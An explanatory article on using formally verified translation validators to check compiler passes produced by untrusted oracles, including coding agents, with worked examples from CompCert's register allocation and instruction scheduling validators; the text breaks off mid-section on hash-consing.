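# Grading AI-written compiler passes with verified translation validators

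## What does it mean to check a compiler pass each time it runs?

Translation validation checks that a compiler has translated a program correctly each time it runs, instead of proving that the compiler never errs. A second program, the validator, compares the compiler's input with its output and accepts or rejects the translation. A verified validator comes with a computer-checked mathematical proof that it accepts no wrong translation. Researchers developed the method in the late 1990s for compilers that people wrote. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision, can now write whole compilers, and whoever grades their work needs grounds for accepting code that perhaps nobody has read.

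### Passes, behaviours and refinement

A compiler turns source code, such as C, into processor instructions through a series of steps called passes. Each pass takes the program in some internal form (an intermediate representation) and produces a program in the same form or in one closer to machine code. CompCert is a C compiler from the French research institute INRIA with a machine-checked correctness proof. It had 14 passes and 8 intermediate languages when Leroy described it in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*. Some of its passes only translate, such as the one that replaces C's several kinds of loop with infinite loops and explicit exits. Others optimise, such as constant propagation, which replaces a variable with a number when the compiler can work out the variable's value in advance.

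Judging whether a pass is correct requires a definition of what a program means. A formal semantics is a set of mathematical rules that defines the observable behaviours of every program in a language. In CompCert, a behaviour consists of the program's input and output operations and whether it stops, runs forever or "goes wrong". It does not include running time, so a pass that makes programs a hundred times slower can still be correct. A program goes wrong when it performs an operation that the language does not define, such as reading beyond the end of an array. The C standard calls this undefined behaviour. The standard places no requirements on a program that reaches undefined behaviour, so C compilers may optimise as if it never happened.

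The obvious requirement, that the input and output programs have exactly the same behaviours, turns out to be too strict. Suppose a pass turns the first line below into the second:

```
q = 100 / n;  print(n + 1);
print(n + 1);
```

Nothing uses `q`, so the pass deletes the division. Both lines print the same number unless `n` is zero, in which case the first line goes wrong and the second prints 1. This change in behaviour is allowed because C doesn't define what the original program does when `n` is zero. A compiler may also choose among behaviours when the language permits several. For example, C doesn't specify whether `f()` or `g()` runs first in `f() + g()`. If both functions print something, the source program has two possible outputs, and the compiled program may have only one of them.

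Refinement is the relation that allows for both. Write S for the program that enters the pass, C for the program that leaves it (not the language), and S ⇓ B for "S can execute with behaviour B". Leroy's definition is then

S safe ⟹ (for all B, C ⇓ B ⟹ S ⇓ B),

where "S safe" means that S cannot go wrong. If the input program is safe, in other words, everything the output program can do is something the input program could have done. The relation has a direction. A pass that ran the example backwards and inserted the division would fail it, because with `n` at zero a program that used to print 1 would now go wrong.

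Which optimisations the definition permits depends on the underlying semantics. A coding agent wrote the Axon compiler in 2026 under the supervision of Martin Rinard, a computer scientist at MIT and the National University of Singapore. Axon's semantics treat division by zero as an ordinary outcome. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) defines refinement so that the output program may halt with particular values, run forever or divide by zero only if the input program could do the same. Taken literally, this rules out deleting the division in the example unless `n` cannot be zero. Two compilers can therefore both have a proof of "refinement" but differ on whether this ordinary optimisation is allowed.

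If C refines S, C meets every requirement on its behaviour that S meets. This is stricter than preserving any single requirement. In Leroy's example, a program must print a prime number. If S prints 7 and C prints 11, C still meets that requirement but does not refine S. Refinement is also transitive, so if each pass's output refines its input, the compiler is correct from end to end. This means one can check each pass separately. No property of the compiler can establish whether the source program does what its author wanted.

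### Testing, proving, validating

Someone who receives an unfamiliar pass can test it, prove it correct once for all inputs, or check its output on every run. Testing takes the least effort, but one of the best-known compilers written by a coding agent shows that a good test record can be weak evidence of correctness.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had 16 instances of the model Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch. The instances wrote 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000. The compiler could build a bootable Linux kernel for three processor families, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including the "torture" suite of GCC, the standard open-source C compiler.

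People then tested Claude's C Compiler on random programs. Tools such as Csmith and YARPGen, both from John Regehr's research group, generate C programs to look for miscompilations, cases in which a compiler silently produces code whose behaviour lies outside what the language standard allows. YARPGen can predict what each of its programs should print, but Csmith cannot, so its users compile each program with two compilers, or with one compiler at two settings, and compare the results. This is called differential testing. In an account dated 2 March 2026, Regehr (2026) cites figures from a GitHub issue, according to which Claude's C Compiler had miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. He reduced one of the failures he found himself to a program that divides the unsigned number 3,357,492,005 by 3 and prints the quotient.

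Regehr gave such stripped-down cases to another coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, and asked for repairs. After 11 fixes, an overnight run of about 200,000 tests with each tool found no more bugs. This is fairly good news, because Regehr had thought it possible that the agents had specialised the compiler beyond repair to the tests they developed it with, and they had not. But the clean runs cover only the part of C that the two tools generate, and he has no doubt that more bugs lie outside it. If we treat the tests as independent draws, 200,000 successes put the failure rate for programs from the same generator below about 1.5 in 100,000, at 95% confidence, but give no bound for other programs.

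The bugs were also simple. Regehr compares them to mistakes someone would make writing a C compiler without reading the standard carefully. He notes that random testing of production compilers finds most bugs in the optimiser, which this compiler barely has. A pass that optimises aggressively has many more ways to be wrong. Long commercial use does not remove compiler bugs. SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* reports that three days of random testing, with help from AI agents, found 40 programs that ptxas, Nvidia's compiler for graphics processors, miscompiles. A week later the total was about 80, though some probably share a cause.

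A proof covers the inputs that no test generator produces. Leroy treats a compiler as a function that takes a source program and returns either compiled code or an error. He calls it verified if there is a formal proof that, for every source program, any code it returns refines that program. But the proof is about the compiler's own code, and Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman complained in *Translation Validation* (1998) that even a minor revision means redoing it, so verification tends to freeze a compiler's design.

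Pnueli and his co-authors instead left the compiler alone and checked its results. Their compiler translated SIGNAL, a language for systems that react continuously to their surroundings, into C. After each run, a program called the analyzer compared the source with the generated code. It produced either a proof that the generated code correctly implemented the source or a counterexample, a scenario in which the two behaved differently. A much smaller program then checked the proof. They kept this checker so simple that they considered it almost "verifiable by inspection". Since the comparison doesn't depend on how the compiler produced its output, the compiler's developers can change it as often as they like.

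### The accept-or-reject design

In its modern form the design fits in a few lines. The untrusted program that does the transformation goes by the name of oracle.

```
run_pass(S):
    C = oracle(S)            # untrusted
    if validate(S, C):       # has a soundness proof
        return C
    else:
        return REJECTED
```

Everything depends on one property of `validate`, its soundness:

for all programs S and C, if validate(S, C) = true, then C refines S.

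*A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) states as a theorem, with a one-line proof, that any compiler combined with a verified validator is a verified compiler. If `run_pass(S)` returns a program C, then `validate(S, C)` was true, because `run_pass` returns a program only if it passes that test. Soundness holds for every pair of programs, so C refines S.

The argument uses no facts about the oracle. The theorem covers every program C, so it holds whether C came from a careful human engineer, a buggy heuristic, a language model or a random number generator. An oracle that crashes or never finishes leaves the user without compiled code, but it does not produce wrong code. The argument does assume that the validator examines the program that actually entered the pass and the one that the compiler goes on to use, and that the oracle cannot alter the validator while it runs. Axon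 checks part of this by comparing the original program as the optimisation recorded it with the one that the optimisation received, and it rejects the result if they differ.

Soundness alone does not make a validator useful. A validator that rejects everything is sound, just as, in Leroy's example, a compiler that always reports an error counts as verified. The converse property, completeness, means that the validator accepts whenever C refines S. No validator for a full programming language can be both sound and complete. Suppose S is the program `print(0)`, and C runs some silent computation P before printing 0. C refines S exactly when P halts, so a validator that was always right about such pairs would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible. A sound validator must therefore reject some correct transformations. How often these false rejections happen on real programs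 is an empirical question.

*Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) describes an early validator for a compiler in everyday use. It compared the program before and after each of several GCC optimisations, and inferred which points and variables in the two versions corresponded without help from GCC. Necula reported that building it took about as much work as writing one compiler pass. It handled programs as large as GCC itself and the Linux kernel, and pinpointed a known GCC bug, but it made compilation four times slower. False alarms were rare for most optimisations, but for some they occurred in about 10% of the compiled functions. That rate is tolerable in a debugging aid, which is what Necula intended, but a compiler that discards whatever its validator rejects would lose the optimisation in about one function out of ten.

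A validator has less to infer if the compiler supplies evidence that its output is correct. Rinard (1999), in *Credible Compilation*, proposed that the compiler emit a proof with every transformed program. Leroy describes this as the extreme case of a compiler passing hints to its validator. A certificate is such a proof, or the data from which a checker can complete one. In Rinard's example, a loop repeatedly executes `i = i + x + y`, where `x` is always 1 and `y` is always 2, and constant propagation turns the instruction into `i = i + 3`. The certificate lists facts that hold at particular points in the program (here `x = 1` and `y = 2`) and pairs of variables that have equal values in the two versions.

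The checker confirms these claims one instruction at a time. Control reaches the test at the top of the loop either on first entry or after an earlier round. On first entry, the program has just set `y` to 2, and `x` was already 1. On later rounds, both facts held before the last instruction of the loop, which changes neither variable. So both facts hold at the test and still hold at the addition, where `i + x + y` and `i + 3` are therefore equal. A false claim would have failed at one of these steps. Finding the right facts is often the hard part of an optimisation, and the untrusted oracle does it. In the pseudocode, the oracle now returns a certificate along with C, `validate` takes it as a third argument, and soundness has to hold for every possible certificate, including false ones. Rinard hoped in 1999 that this approach would let large groups of people who did not trust one another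 work on the same compiler.

Necula's validator had no soundness proof, so its acceptance of a compilation is only as reliable as its code. He notes that a validator needs much the same rules of algebra and memory as the compiler. In one of his examples, both GCC and the validator assume that writing to an array element leaves a separate global variable unchanged, which is false if the index runs past the end of the array. The assumption is acceptable in C because such a write is undefined behaviour. But if a compiler and a validator shared an assumption that the language didn't justify, the validator would accept the wrong result. A validator's soundness can be proved only if each of its rules follows from the formal semantics. Leroy considers verifying the validator an attractive alternative to verifying the compiler, provided that the validator is smaller and simpler. That condition may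 hold for some passes and not others.

### After a rejection

The pseudocode does not specify what the compiler does after `REJECTED`. It could stop with an error, as CompCert does when its validator rejects a register allocation. CompCert's *Module Allocation* documents this design, in which an external oracle produces the allocation and a validator checks it. Rideau and Leroy proved the validator sound in the proof assistant Coq in *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling*. The compiler cannot continue with the unallocated program, because that program uses an unlimited supply of temporary variables and the next pass expects hardware registers and stack locations.

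If a pass's input and output have the same form, the compiler can keep the input when a check fails. The input needs no further check, since every program refines itself. In *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler*, Rinard (2026) checks only these passes each time they run. When the checker rejects an optimisation, Axon drops it and moves on to the next. The two phases that change the program's form have conventional proofs for all inputs, partly because a checker might reject their output and leave Axon with nothing to compile. Axon therefore always turns a well-formed program into assembly code that is correct according to its formal model of the processor, though possibly unoptimised.

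A false rejection in CompCert's allocator makes the build fail, so somebody will report it. In Axon the build succeeds and the program runs more slowly than it might have, so rejections can go unnoticed unless someone looks for them. The coding agent had developed Axon against a small set of numerical benchmarks. When Rinard later had Axon tested on random inputs, most of the inputs exposed either a rejected certificate or a defect in one of the parts that no proof covers.

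## How does CompCert check register allocation?

Register allocation decides where each of a program's values is stored while the program runs. In CompCert, an unverified OCaml program chooses these locations and rewrites the code to use them, and a verified validator then compares the result with the input. Rideau and Leroy published the validation algorithm in 2010. It is short enough to explain in full, largely because they designed it for this one pass and knew in advance which changes an allocator needs to make.

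### The allocator's job

The pass takes functions in RTL (Register Transfer Language), an intermediate form whose instructions roughly match a processor's but work on variables. A function can use any number of variables. The pass produces functions in LTL (Location Transfer Language), where locations replace the variables. A location is either a processor register or a stack slot, which is a few bytes of memory belonging to the running function. The allocator can use as many stack slots as it needs, but they are slower than the few registers available.

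A variable is live at a point in the program if a later instruction may read its current value. Two variables that are never live at the same time can share a register. If more variables are live than there are registers, the allocator spills some of them by inserting instructions that copy their values from registers to stack slots. Before an instruction that needs a spilled value in a register, it inserts a reload, which copies the value back. The allocator can also coalesce two variables by giving them the same location, which lets it remove copies between them such as `y := x`. It inserts other moves to put the arguments of a function call where the called function expects them. Finally, it may delete a calculation whose result no instruction reads.

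Register allocators commonly build a graph with a node for each variable and an edge between any two variables that must not share a register. They then colour the graph, using one colour per register, so that connected nodes have different colours. Finding such a colouring is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every graph and compilers use heuristics. In 2012, CompCert used iterated register coalescing, a heuristic that George and Appel published in 1996. An intern at Gallium, a research group at INRIA, described it in the summer of 2012 as very effective but also quite complicated.

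A correctness proof for a graph-colouring heuristic has to account for all its bookkeeping as it merges nodes, sets them aside and brings them back. But most of its decisions, such as which variable to spill or which copy to remove, affect only the speed of the compiled program. To check a finished colouring, a validator only has to confirm that the two ends of every edge have different colours. Leroy calls graph colouring a paradigmatic example of an algorithm that is easier to validate after the fact than to prove correct.

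### Matching the instructions

The validator works on one function at a time. It first confirms that the RTL and LTL versions perform the same operations in the same order, without yet checking where the operands are stored.

In the 2010 prototype, the allocator returned the LTL code with a small certificate that mapped points in the LTL function to the corresponding points in the RTL function. For each pair of points, the validator compares the two instructions. An addition must correspond to an addition, and a load must read the same kind of data and calculate the address in the same way. Each variable must also suit its location. A 32-bit integer may go into the 32-bit x86 register EAX or a four-byte stack slot, but not into the 16-bit register AX or the floating-point register XMM0. Because the allocator may delete unused calculations, an arithmetic operation or a load may correspond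 to an instruction that does nothing, but a store to memory, a function call or a branch may not disappear.

The allocator inserted any LTL instructions outside the map, and these must all be moves. After each pair of matching instructions, the validator follows any inserted moves to the next mapped instruction and checks that it is the right one. The validator rejects any chain of moves that loops, because the loop could make a program that used to finish run forever.

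### Following values backwards

Once the instructions match, the validator only has to check that each operation reads the right data. For each point in the LTL function, it computes a set E of equations of the form "variable = location" that must hold there for the rest of the RTL and LTL executions to agree. For example, `x = R1` means that the value of `x` in the RTL program equals the contents of register R1 at the matching point of the LTL program.

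The validator works from the end of the function towards its beginning. Suppose the RTL instruction is x := op(x₁, …, xₙ), the LTL instruction is ℓ := op(ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ), and the equations E must hold afterwards. Then the equations that must hold before are

E′ = (E \ {x = ℓ}) ∪ {x₁ = ℓ₁, …, xₙ = ℓₙ}.

The checker removes the equation x = ℓ because the two instructions make it true. They apply the same operator, so equal operands give equal results. The new equations require the operands to be equal.

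The rule has a side condition because both instructions also destroy an old value. Every equation x′ = ℓ′ in E must either be x = ℓ itself or relate a different variable to a location that shares no storage with ℓ. If an equation fails this test, the validator rejects the allocation. An equation fails when the LTL instruction overwrites a location that should still hold another variable, or when later code reads `x` from a second location that still contains the old value.

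An inserted move ℓ₂ := ℓ₁ has no counterpart in the RTL program. Before the move, ℓ₁ must contain whatever ℓ₂ must contain after it, so the validator replaces ℓ₂ with ℓ₁ in every equation.

In this example, a function receives `a` in R1 and `b` in R2 and must return its result in R1. The right-hand column, read from the bottom up, shows the equations that must hold before each line.

```
RTL            LTL               needed before this line
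x := a + b     R2 := R1 + R2     a = R1, b = R2
y := x * a     R1 := R2 * R1     x = R2, a = R1
return y       return            y = R1
```

Before the return, `y` must be in R1. The multiplication puts it there if `x` is in R2 and `a` is in R1. The addition writes to `x` and R2, which makes `x = R2` true. It doesn't affect `a = R1`, because it writes to neither `a` nor R1. The addition's operands require `a = R1`, which is already in the set, and `b = R2`. Both equations are guaranteed to hold when the function starts, so the validator accepts.

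Now suppose the allocator puts `x` in R1 instead, overlooking that the multiplication still needs `a`:

```
RTL            LTL               needed before this line
x := a + b     R1 := R1 + R2     rejected
y := x * a     R1 := R1 * R1     x = R1, a = R1
return y       return            y = R1
```

When the validator reaches the addition, `a = R1` is still in the set, but the LTL instruction overwrites R1 with the value of `x`, so the side condition fails. The allocation really is wrong. For `a` = 2 and `b` = 3, the RTL function returns 10 and the LTL function returns 25. A test with `b` = 0 would miss the mistake because `x` and `a` would be equal.

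The allocator could keep `x` in R1 if it saved `a` on the stack first. This version contains a spill and a reload:

```
RTL            LTL               needed before this line
               slot := R1        a = R1, b = R2
x := a + b     R1 := R1 + R2     a = slot, a = R1, b = R2
               R2 := slot        x = R1, a = slot
y := x * a     R1 := R1 * R2     x = R1, a = R2
return y       return            y = R1
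```

The multiplication requires `a = R2`. Working backwards, the validator reaches the reload and changes this equation to `a = slot`. The addition doesn't affect the new equation because the slot and R1 are separate storage. At the spill, the validator changes the equation to `a = R1`. It accepts this version using only its rule for moves, with no separate rule for spilling.

If the allocator removed a copy `y := x`, the validator replaces `y` with `x` in every equation. If the allocator deleted a calculation, no equation may mention the variable that the calculation set. For a function call, the validator adds equations that require the arguments to be in the places specified by the calling convention. After the call, no equation may rely on a register that the called function is allowed to overwrite.

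Two locations can have different names and still share storage. On a 64-bit x86 processor, the register RAX contains the 32-bit register EAX, which contains the 16-bit AX, which contains the 8-bit AL and AH. AL and AH don't overlap each other, but every other pair does. If RAX holds a 64-bit variable that the program still needs, an allocator must not put a 32-bit variable in EAX. Stack slots can overlap too. An eight-byte slot at offset 0 shares bytes 4 to 7 with a four-byte slot at offset 4. In the formal semantics of LTL, writing to a location leaves every partly overlapping location with an unspecified value, so the validator must reject an allocation if a later instruction relies on such a value. An earlier validator for register allocation, by Huang, Childers and Soffa, did not handle overlapping registers and had no soundness proof.

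The analysis could also run forwards and collect the equations known to hold, but in a long stretch of code without branches, the forward sets grow with every instruction. The backward sets contain only the equations that later instructions depend on. The variables in a backward set are the live variables at that point in the code.

### Loops and function entry

In straight-line code, the validator needs only one pass, from bottom to top. At a branch, it takes the union of the equations required by each possible next instruction, because the program could take any of those paths. In a loop, the equations at the top depend on those at the bottom, which depend on those at the top. The validator therefore starts with an empty set of equations at every point and applies the rules repeatedly until no set changes. This process ends because the sets only grow and a function has finitely many variables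 and locations.

For example, this loop adds `a` to `s` as long as a counter `n` is positive:

```
1: if n > 0 goto 2 else goto 4
2: s := s + a
3: n := n - 1; goto 1
4: return s
```

Suppose the allocator keeps `s` in R1 and mistakenly puts both `a` and `n` in R2. The return needs `s = R1`, and the test at line 1 adds `n = R2`. Line 3 writes to `n` and R2, which is compatible with both equations. Line 2 then adds `a = R2`, which the analysis carries back to line 1 and, on the next round, to line 3. The write to R2 there would destroy `a`, so the validator rejects the allocation. If `n` were in R3 instead, line 3 would not affect `a = R2`. The round after that would add no new equations, and the analysis would stop.

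When the sets stop changing, the validator checks the equations needed at the start of the function. An equation about a parameter must match the location where the calling convention places that parameter.

Other variables can appear in the entry equations too. Rideau and Leroy discuss a C function much like this one:

```
int g(int n) {
  int r;
  if (n > 0) r = n - 1;
  if (n > 0) return r;
  return 0;
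}
```

The function never reads `r` before setting it, because both conditions are the same. But the analysis treats the two branches as independent, so it includes a path that skips the assignment and then returns `r`. This path requires an equation for `r` at the start of the function. A validator that allowed entry equations only for parameters would therefore reject every correct allocation of this function. Rideau and Leroy avoid this by ignoring entry equations about variables that are not parameters. This is safe because a program that reads such a variable before setting it has undefined behaviour, so the allocated code may do anything, and in any other program the variable's initial value doesn't matter.

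The invariant in the soundness proof is that whenever the two programs reach matching points, their memories are identical and the equations for that point hold. The proof shows that each step of the RTL program corresponds to one or more steps of the LTL program, where any extra steps are inserted moves, and that the invariant holds again afterward. Its main lemmas correspond to the rules above. This shows that the LTL program does whatever a safe RTL program does. Refinement requires the converse, but both languages are deterministic, so a program has only one behaviour for given inputs, and Leroy notes that this makes the two directions equivalent.

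### What each design costs to prove

CompCert already used a validator for part of register allocation before 2010. Its original design ran the George–Appel heuristic in unverified OCaml and then checked only the colouring. The validator checked that variables joined by an edge in the interference graph had different locations, that no variable was in a register forbidden to it, and that integers and floating-point numbers were in the right kind of register. If any check failed, compilation stopped.

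Checking only the colouring gives the same guarantee about the compiled code, but it leaves the untrusted program much less freedom. Somebody still has to prove that CompCert correctly builds the graph, rewrites the code and inserts spills and reloads. According to Rideau and Leroy, these proofs took 4,300 lines of Coq. To keep the proofs manageable, CompCert used a very simple spilling strategy. It kept a few registers free, loaded each spilled variable into one of them before every use, and stored the variable again after every change.

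This was adequate on the PowerPC, which has many registers, but not on the 32-bit x86. The Gallium intern wrote a deliberately unfavourable C function with eight parameters and eight loops. CompCert 1.10 put five of the parameters in stack slots. In the loop the intern examined, the compiled code loaded and stored one of these parameters on every iteration, although its value could have stayed in a register. The program took 1.3 seconds when compiled with CompCert and 0.269 seconds with GCC at its first optimisation level, though GCC's other optimisations explain some of the gap.

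Blazy, Robillard and Appel instead proved an implementation of the heuristic itself correct, in *Formal verification of coalescing graph-coloring register allocation* (2010). The intern puts their proof at 4,800 lines. Rideau and Leroy estimate that fully verifying CompCert's original allocation and spilling passes takes more than 10,000 lines in total. Since 4,800 and 4,300 add up to only 9,100, the two sources probably count lines differently.

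Rideau and Leroy's validator is about 350 lines of code with a 900-line soundness proof. That is less than three lines of proof per line of code, compared with the six to eight they consider typical for Coq.

| Design | What remains unverified | Proof (lines of Coq) | Can a failed check stop compilation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the colouring only | The colouring heuristic | 4,300 | Yes |
| Verify the heuristic and the other steps | Nothing in these passes | Over 10,000 | No |
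| Check the whole pass | The entire allocator, including spilling | 900 | Yes |

Rideau and Leroy describe the result as a tenfold reduction in proof effort compared with the fully verified design. Compared with the design CompCert was using, the reduction is a little under fivefold, but the new validator also permits better spilling. The fully verified design includes a proof that allocation never fails during compilation, which neither validator can provide.

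Running the validator is cheap. In their prototype, it added 20% to the time for register allocation and 6% to total compilation time.

The intern's project also tested how well the validator works with a new oracle. The intern replaced CompCert's allocator with one that used integer linear programming, an optimisation technique, to decide where to spill. The new allocator needed no correctness proof, so nobody had to prove anything about integer linear programming. The validator and its proof did need work, because CompCert's intermediate languages and memory model had changed since 2010 and the intern had also changed LTL. The allocator itself was not a success. The artificial example ran much faster, but results on CompCert's ordinary benchmarks were mixed, and compiling them took about five minutes instead of two seconds.

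### What CompCert runs today

At the time of the intern's post, the official release still used the older colouring check. That changed in June 2013, when version 2.0 introduced "a new register allocator based on a posteriori validation", according to CompCert's release history. The latest version listed there is 3.17, from February 2026. CompCert also has safety-critical users. In March 2026 the project announced that the compiler had been qualified for an avionics computer on ATR 42 and ATR 72 aircraft. The German company AbsInt led the qualification with guidance from Airbus.

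CompCert's current source cites the 2010 paper as the origin of its algorithm. The file that contains the validator declares the allocator, `regalloc`, as a function with a type but no definition, and a comment refers the reader to `backend/Regalloc.ml`. That OCaml file, which is unproved, contains all the choices about colouring, spilling and coalescing. The validator is proved Coq code, which CompCert's developers translate into OCaml automatically and link with the allocator.

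Unlike in the prototype, the allocator now turns each RTL instruction into a block of LTL instructions and gives the block the same number as the original instruction. A store, for example, becomes a block containing any moves it needs, the store itself and a jump to the next block. The validator can therefore match instructions to blocks by number and no longer needs a map from the allocator. It recognises 20 shapes of block, including several for 64-bit integers, which occupy two registers on 32-bit processors. To handle these integers, each equation now also specifies whether it concerns a whole variable or only its high or low half.

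Rideau and Leroy's prototype searched the whole set of equations each time it tested the side condition, and they wondered whether a better data structure existed. The current validator keeps two copies of each set, one sorted by variable and one by location, so it can quickly find all the equations that a write might affect. The validator has also grown with the languages it covers, so the prototype's 350 lines are no longer a good guide to its size.

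The allocator's choices are also still changing. AbsInt's *CompCert 3.17* mentions that the compiler now favours registers x10 to x15 on RISC-V processors to make the code easier to compress.

### Rejections in practice

When the validator rejects an allocation, the user sees a short error message. The second allocation in the worked example, which overwrites `a`, would produce a message of the form "At PC 7: invalid register allocation". The number refers to an instruction in RTL, not a line of the C program. If the instructions do not match, the message is "unmatched block" instead, and a wrong equation at the start of the function gives "invalid register allocation at entry point". None of the messages includes the variable or register that caused the problem. Rideau and Leroy acknowledge that their validator lacks the meaningful explanations produced by that of Huang, Childers and Soffa.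 A C programmer can do little except report the error or rewrite the function and hope for a different allocation.

Rideau and Leroy saw no false rejections on CompCert's test suite, even though they reduced the number of registers that survive function calls to force more spilling. The validator found several mistakes in their own implementation of a more ambitious spilling strategy. They conjecture that it accepts every correct allocation that only renames variables, inserts moves, and deletes operations and loads. They did not prove this, and consider it difficult even to state formally.

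There appears to be no published report of a false rejection since then, but compilations have failed in this part of the compiler for other reasons. AbsInt's *CompCert Release 17.10* lists a fix for an assertion failure in register allocation, and AbsInt's *CompCert Release 25.04* (2025) lists a fix for an assertion failure in spilling, which affected ARM functions with many floating-point arguments. An assertion failure means that a program stopped because it detected an inconsistency in its own state, so these look like faults in the allocator rather than false rejections by the validator. AbsInt's *CompCert Release 23.10* (2023) also removed a limit on how many rounds of spilling the allocator could attempt.

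An older entry, CompCert's *Release 3.0, 2017-02-10* (2017), reports a fix for "wrong register allocation for some calls to function pointers" on ARM and x86, but does not specify whether the validator caught the mistake. If it did, users would have seen a failed compilation. If wrong code reached users instead, the cause must have been something that the soundness theorem takes for granted, such as the formal description of the processor.

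The good record on false rejections depends on the oracle's developers knowing what the validator accepts. It is easy to write a correct allocation that the validator rejects. In the worked example, the allocator could replace `R2 := R1 + R2` with `R2 := R2 + R1` without changing the result. But the validator pairs operands in order and has no rule that addition is commutative, so it would require `a = R2` and `b = R1` at the start of the function and reject the allocation. An allocator could have a good reason to swap the operands, since many x86 instructions must overwrite their first operand with the result.

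Another example is rematerialisation, in which the allocator recomputes a constant where it is needed instead of spilling and reloading it. The validator rejects this because the inserted instruction is not a move. Rideau and Leroy suggested that equations of the form "variable = constant" would solve the problem, but the block shapes in the current source still allow only moves, apart from a few operations that split or join 64-bit integers. *A Translation Validation Algorithm for LLVM Register Allocators*, by Lin, Kasampalis and Adve, describes a validator that supports rematerialisation in the LLVM compiler framework. A coding agent writing a new allocator for CompCert could use any search method, but if its allocator used rematerialisation, the validator would reject the correct output just as it would reject a miscompilation.

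## Which other passes can be validated, and what must the validator know?

Every validator can handle only some kinds of change, which is why rematerialisation is ruled out in CompCert. Its designers choose a family of changes, find an argument that those changes are harmless, and prove the argument once. Reordering instructions or moving work out of a loop needs a different argument and usually a different validator. Some optimisations need no validator, because none of the choices left to the untrusted part can make the result incorrect.

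### Oracles that only give hints

Inlining replaces a function call with the body of the called function. Whether this pays off for a particular call is a matter of judgement, so an untrusted program can decide. If proved code then does the replacing, a bad decision makes the program slower or larger but never incorrect. The proof has to show that

for all programs S and all hints h, apply(h, S) refines S.

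This works only if every possible hint is a legitimate choice, as with a yes or no for each call. The claim "`x` is always 1" doesn't qualify because it can be false.

The drawback is that proved code must carry out the whole transformation. *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination* (Monniaux and Six, 2021) puts CompCert's inlining pass at about 560 lines of code and its proof at about 2,100. The paper calls the pass conceptually simple, but the proof has to account for merging two functions' stack frames.

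Instruction scheduling can also use hints. Many small processors start instructions in program order and stall when an instruction needs a result that is not ready. A scheduler fills the stalled cycles by moving other instructions into them. Two instructions must keep their order if one writes a register or memory location that the other reads or writes. The usual method, list scheduling, repeatedly picks the highest-priority instruction that no longer has to wait for an earlier one. Any priorities give a legal order, but good ones make the code run faster.

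Yang, Shirako and Sarkar (2024), in *Fully Verified Instruction Scheduling*, proved a list scheduler correct for every possible priority function. Repeatedly swapping neighbouring, independent instructions can produce any legal reordering, so they proved that one swap preserves the program's behaviour and extended the result to any series of swaps by transitivity. The general framework takes about 3,000 lines of Coq and the list scheduler about 1,000 more. A developer can change the priorities without writing a new proof, but replacing list scheduling with another algorithm requires a proof that the new algorithm keeps dependent instructions in order.

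### Comparing what two blocks compute

A validator removes that last obligation, since it accepts or rejects the finished schedule. In *Formal Verification of Translation Validators* (2008), Tristan and Leroy built two for CompCert, which they believed were the first validators with fully machine-checked proofs. The simpler one handles list scheduling within basic blocks, which are runs of instructions that the program enters only at the top and leaves only at the bottom.

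The validator uses symbolic execution, which means that it runs each block on symbols instead of numbers. Write `a₀` for the value of `a` when the block starts and `Mem₀` for the contents of memory. At the end of the block, every register holds some expression in these starting values. Here are a block and two possible reorderings:

```
original          legal             illegal
x := load(p)      x := load(p)      x := load(p)
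y := x + a        z := a * b        z := a * b
z := a * b        y := x + a        a := b + 1
a := b + 1        a := b + 1        y := x + a
```

Both reorderings put useful work between the load and the addition that waits for it. The version on the right does more of this, but it overwrites `a` before the addition reads it. Symbolic execution gives these final states:

| Register | Original | Legal | Illegal |
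|---|---|---|---|
| x | load(Mem₀, p₀) | load(Mem₀, p₀) | load(Mem₀, p₀) |
| y | load(Mem₀, p₀) + a₀ | load(Mem₀, p₀) + a₀ | load(Mem₀, p₀) + (b₀ + 1) |
| z | a₀ × b₀ | a₀ × b₀ | a₀ × b₀ |
| a | b₀ + 1 | b₀ + 1 | b₀ + 1 |

The validator accepts the middle version and rejects the one on the right, where `y` differs. It does this without working out which instructions depend on which.

Equal final states are not quite enough. The block `x := 1` and the block `x := x / 0; x := 1` both end with 1 in `x`, but the longer one crashes. The validator therefore also records every operation that each block performs. If m₁ and s₁ are the final state and the recorded operations of the original block, and m₂ and s₂ those of the scheduled block, it requires

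m₂ = m₁ and s₂ ⊆ s₁.

The scheduled block may perform fewer operations than the original but no new ones, so it cannot crash where the original did not.

The validator compares expressions symbol by symbol, so it would reject `a + x` in place of `x + a`. Necula's unverified validator for GCC accepted such changes because it also applied rules of algebra, which scheduling doesn't need. The validator also treats memory as a single object, which is a more serious limit. If a scheduler moves a load ahead of a store to a different address, the two symbolic states differ and the validator rejects a correct schedule.

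The validator checks a whole function by pairing up the blocks and requiring the branches between them to be identical. Tristan and Leroy's other validator handles trace scheduling, which also moves instructions past branches. When an instruction moves from above a branch to below it, the scheduler must put a copy on each path that still uses the result. Blocks then no longer match one to one, so this validator compares trees. Each tree contains all the paths from one fixed point to the next. The fixed points are the function's entry, its calls and returns, and the tops of its loops. At a branch, the validator checks that both versions test the same symbolic condition, then follows both sides. At the end of each path, it compares the symbolic states as before.

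The two validators and their proofs took one person-year and came to 10,757 lines of Coq, about two thirds of it proof. The largest part deals with the trees. On CompCert's small test suite, the validators accepted every schedule and exposed one bug in the first version of the trace scheduler. However, the theorem covers only programs that terminate.

Tristan and Leroy believed that a direct proof of either scheduler would be much harder, but acknowledged having no experience to support this. Yang and colleagues dispute this belief for list scheduling. Their proof of about 4,000 lines is no longer than the 2008 validator for blocks, whose components total roughly 4,400. The validator's one remaining advantage is that its proof stays the same for any scheduler that only reorders instructions within blocks.

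### Why the checker needed hash-consing

Validation took about as long as scheduling on most of the 2008 test programs. On an implementation of the encryption standard AES, scheduling the blocks took 56 milliseconds and validating them took 550. Tristan and Leroy traced this to the way their validator compared expressions. Consider this block:

```
r1 := r0 + r0
r2 := r1 + r1
r3 := r2 + r2
...
```

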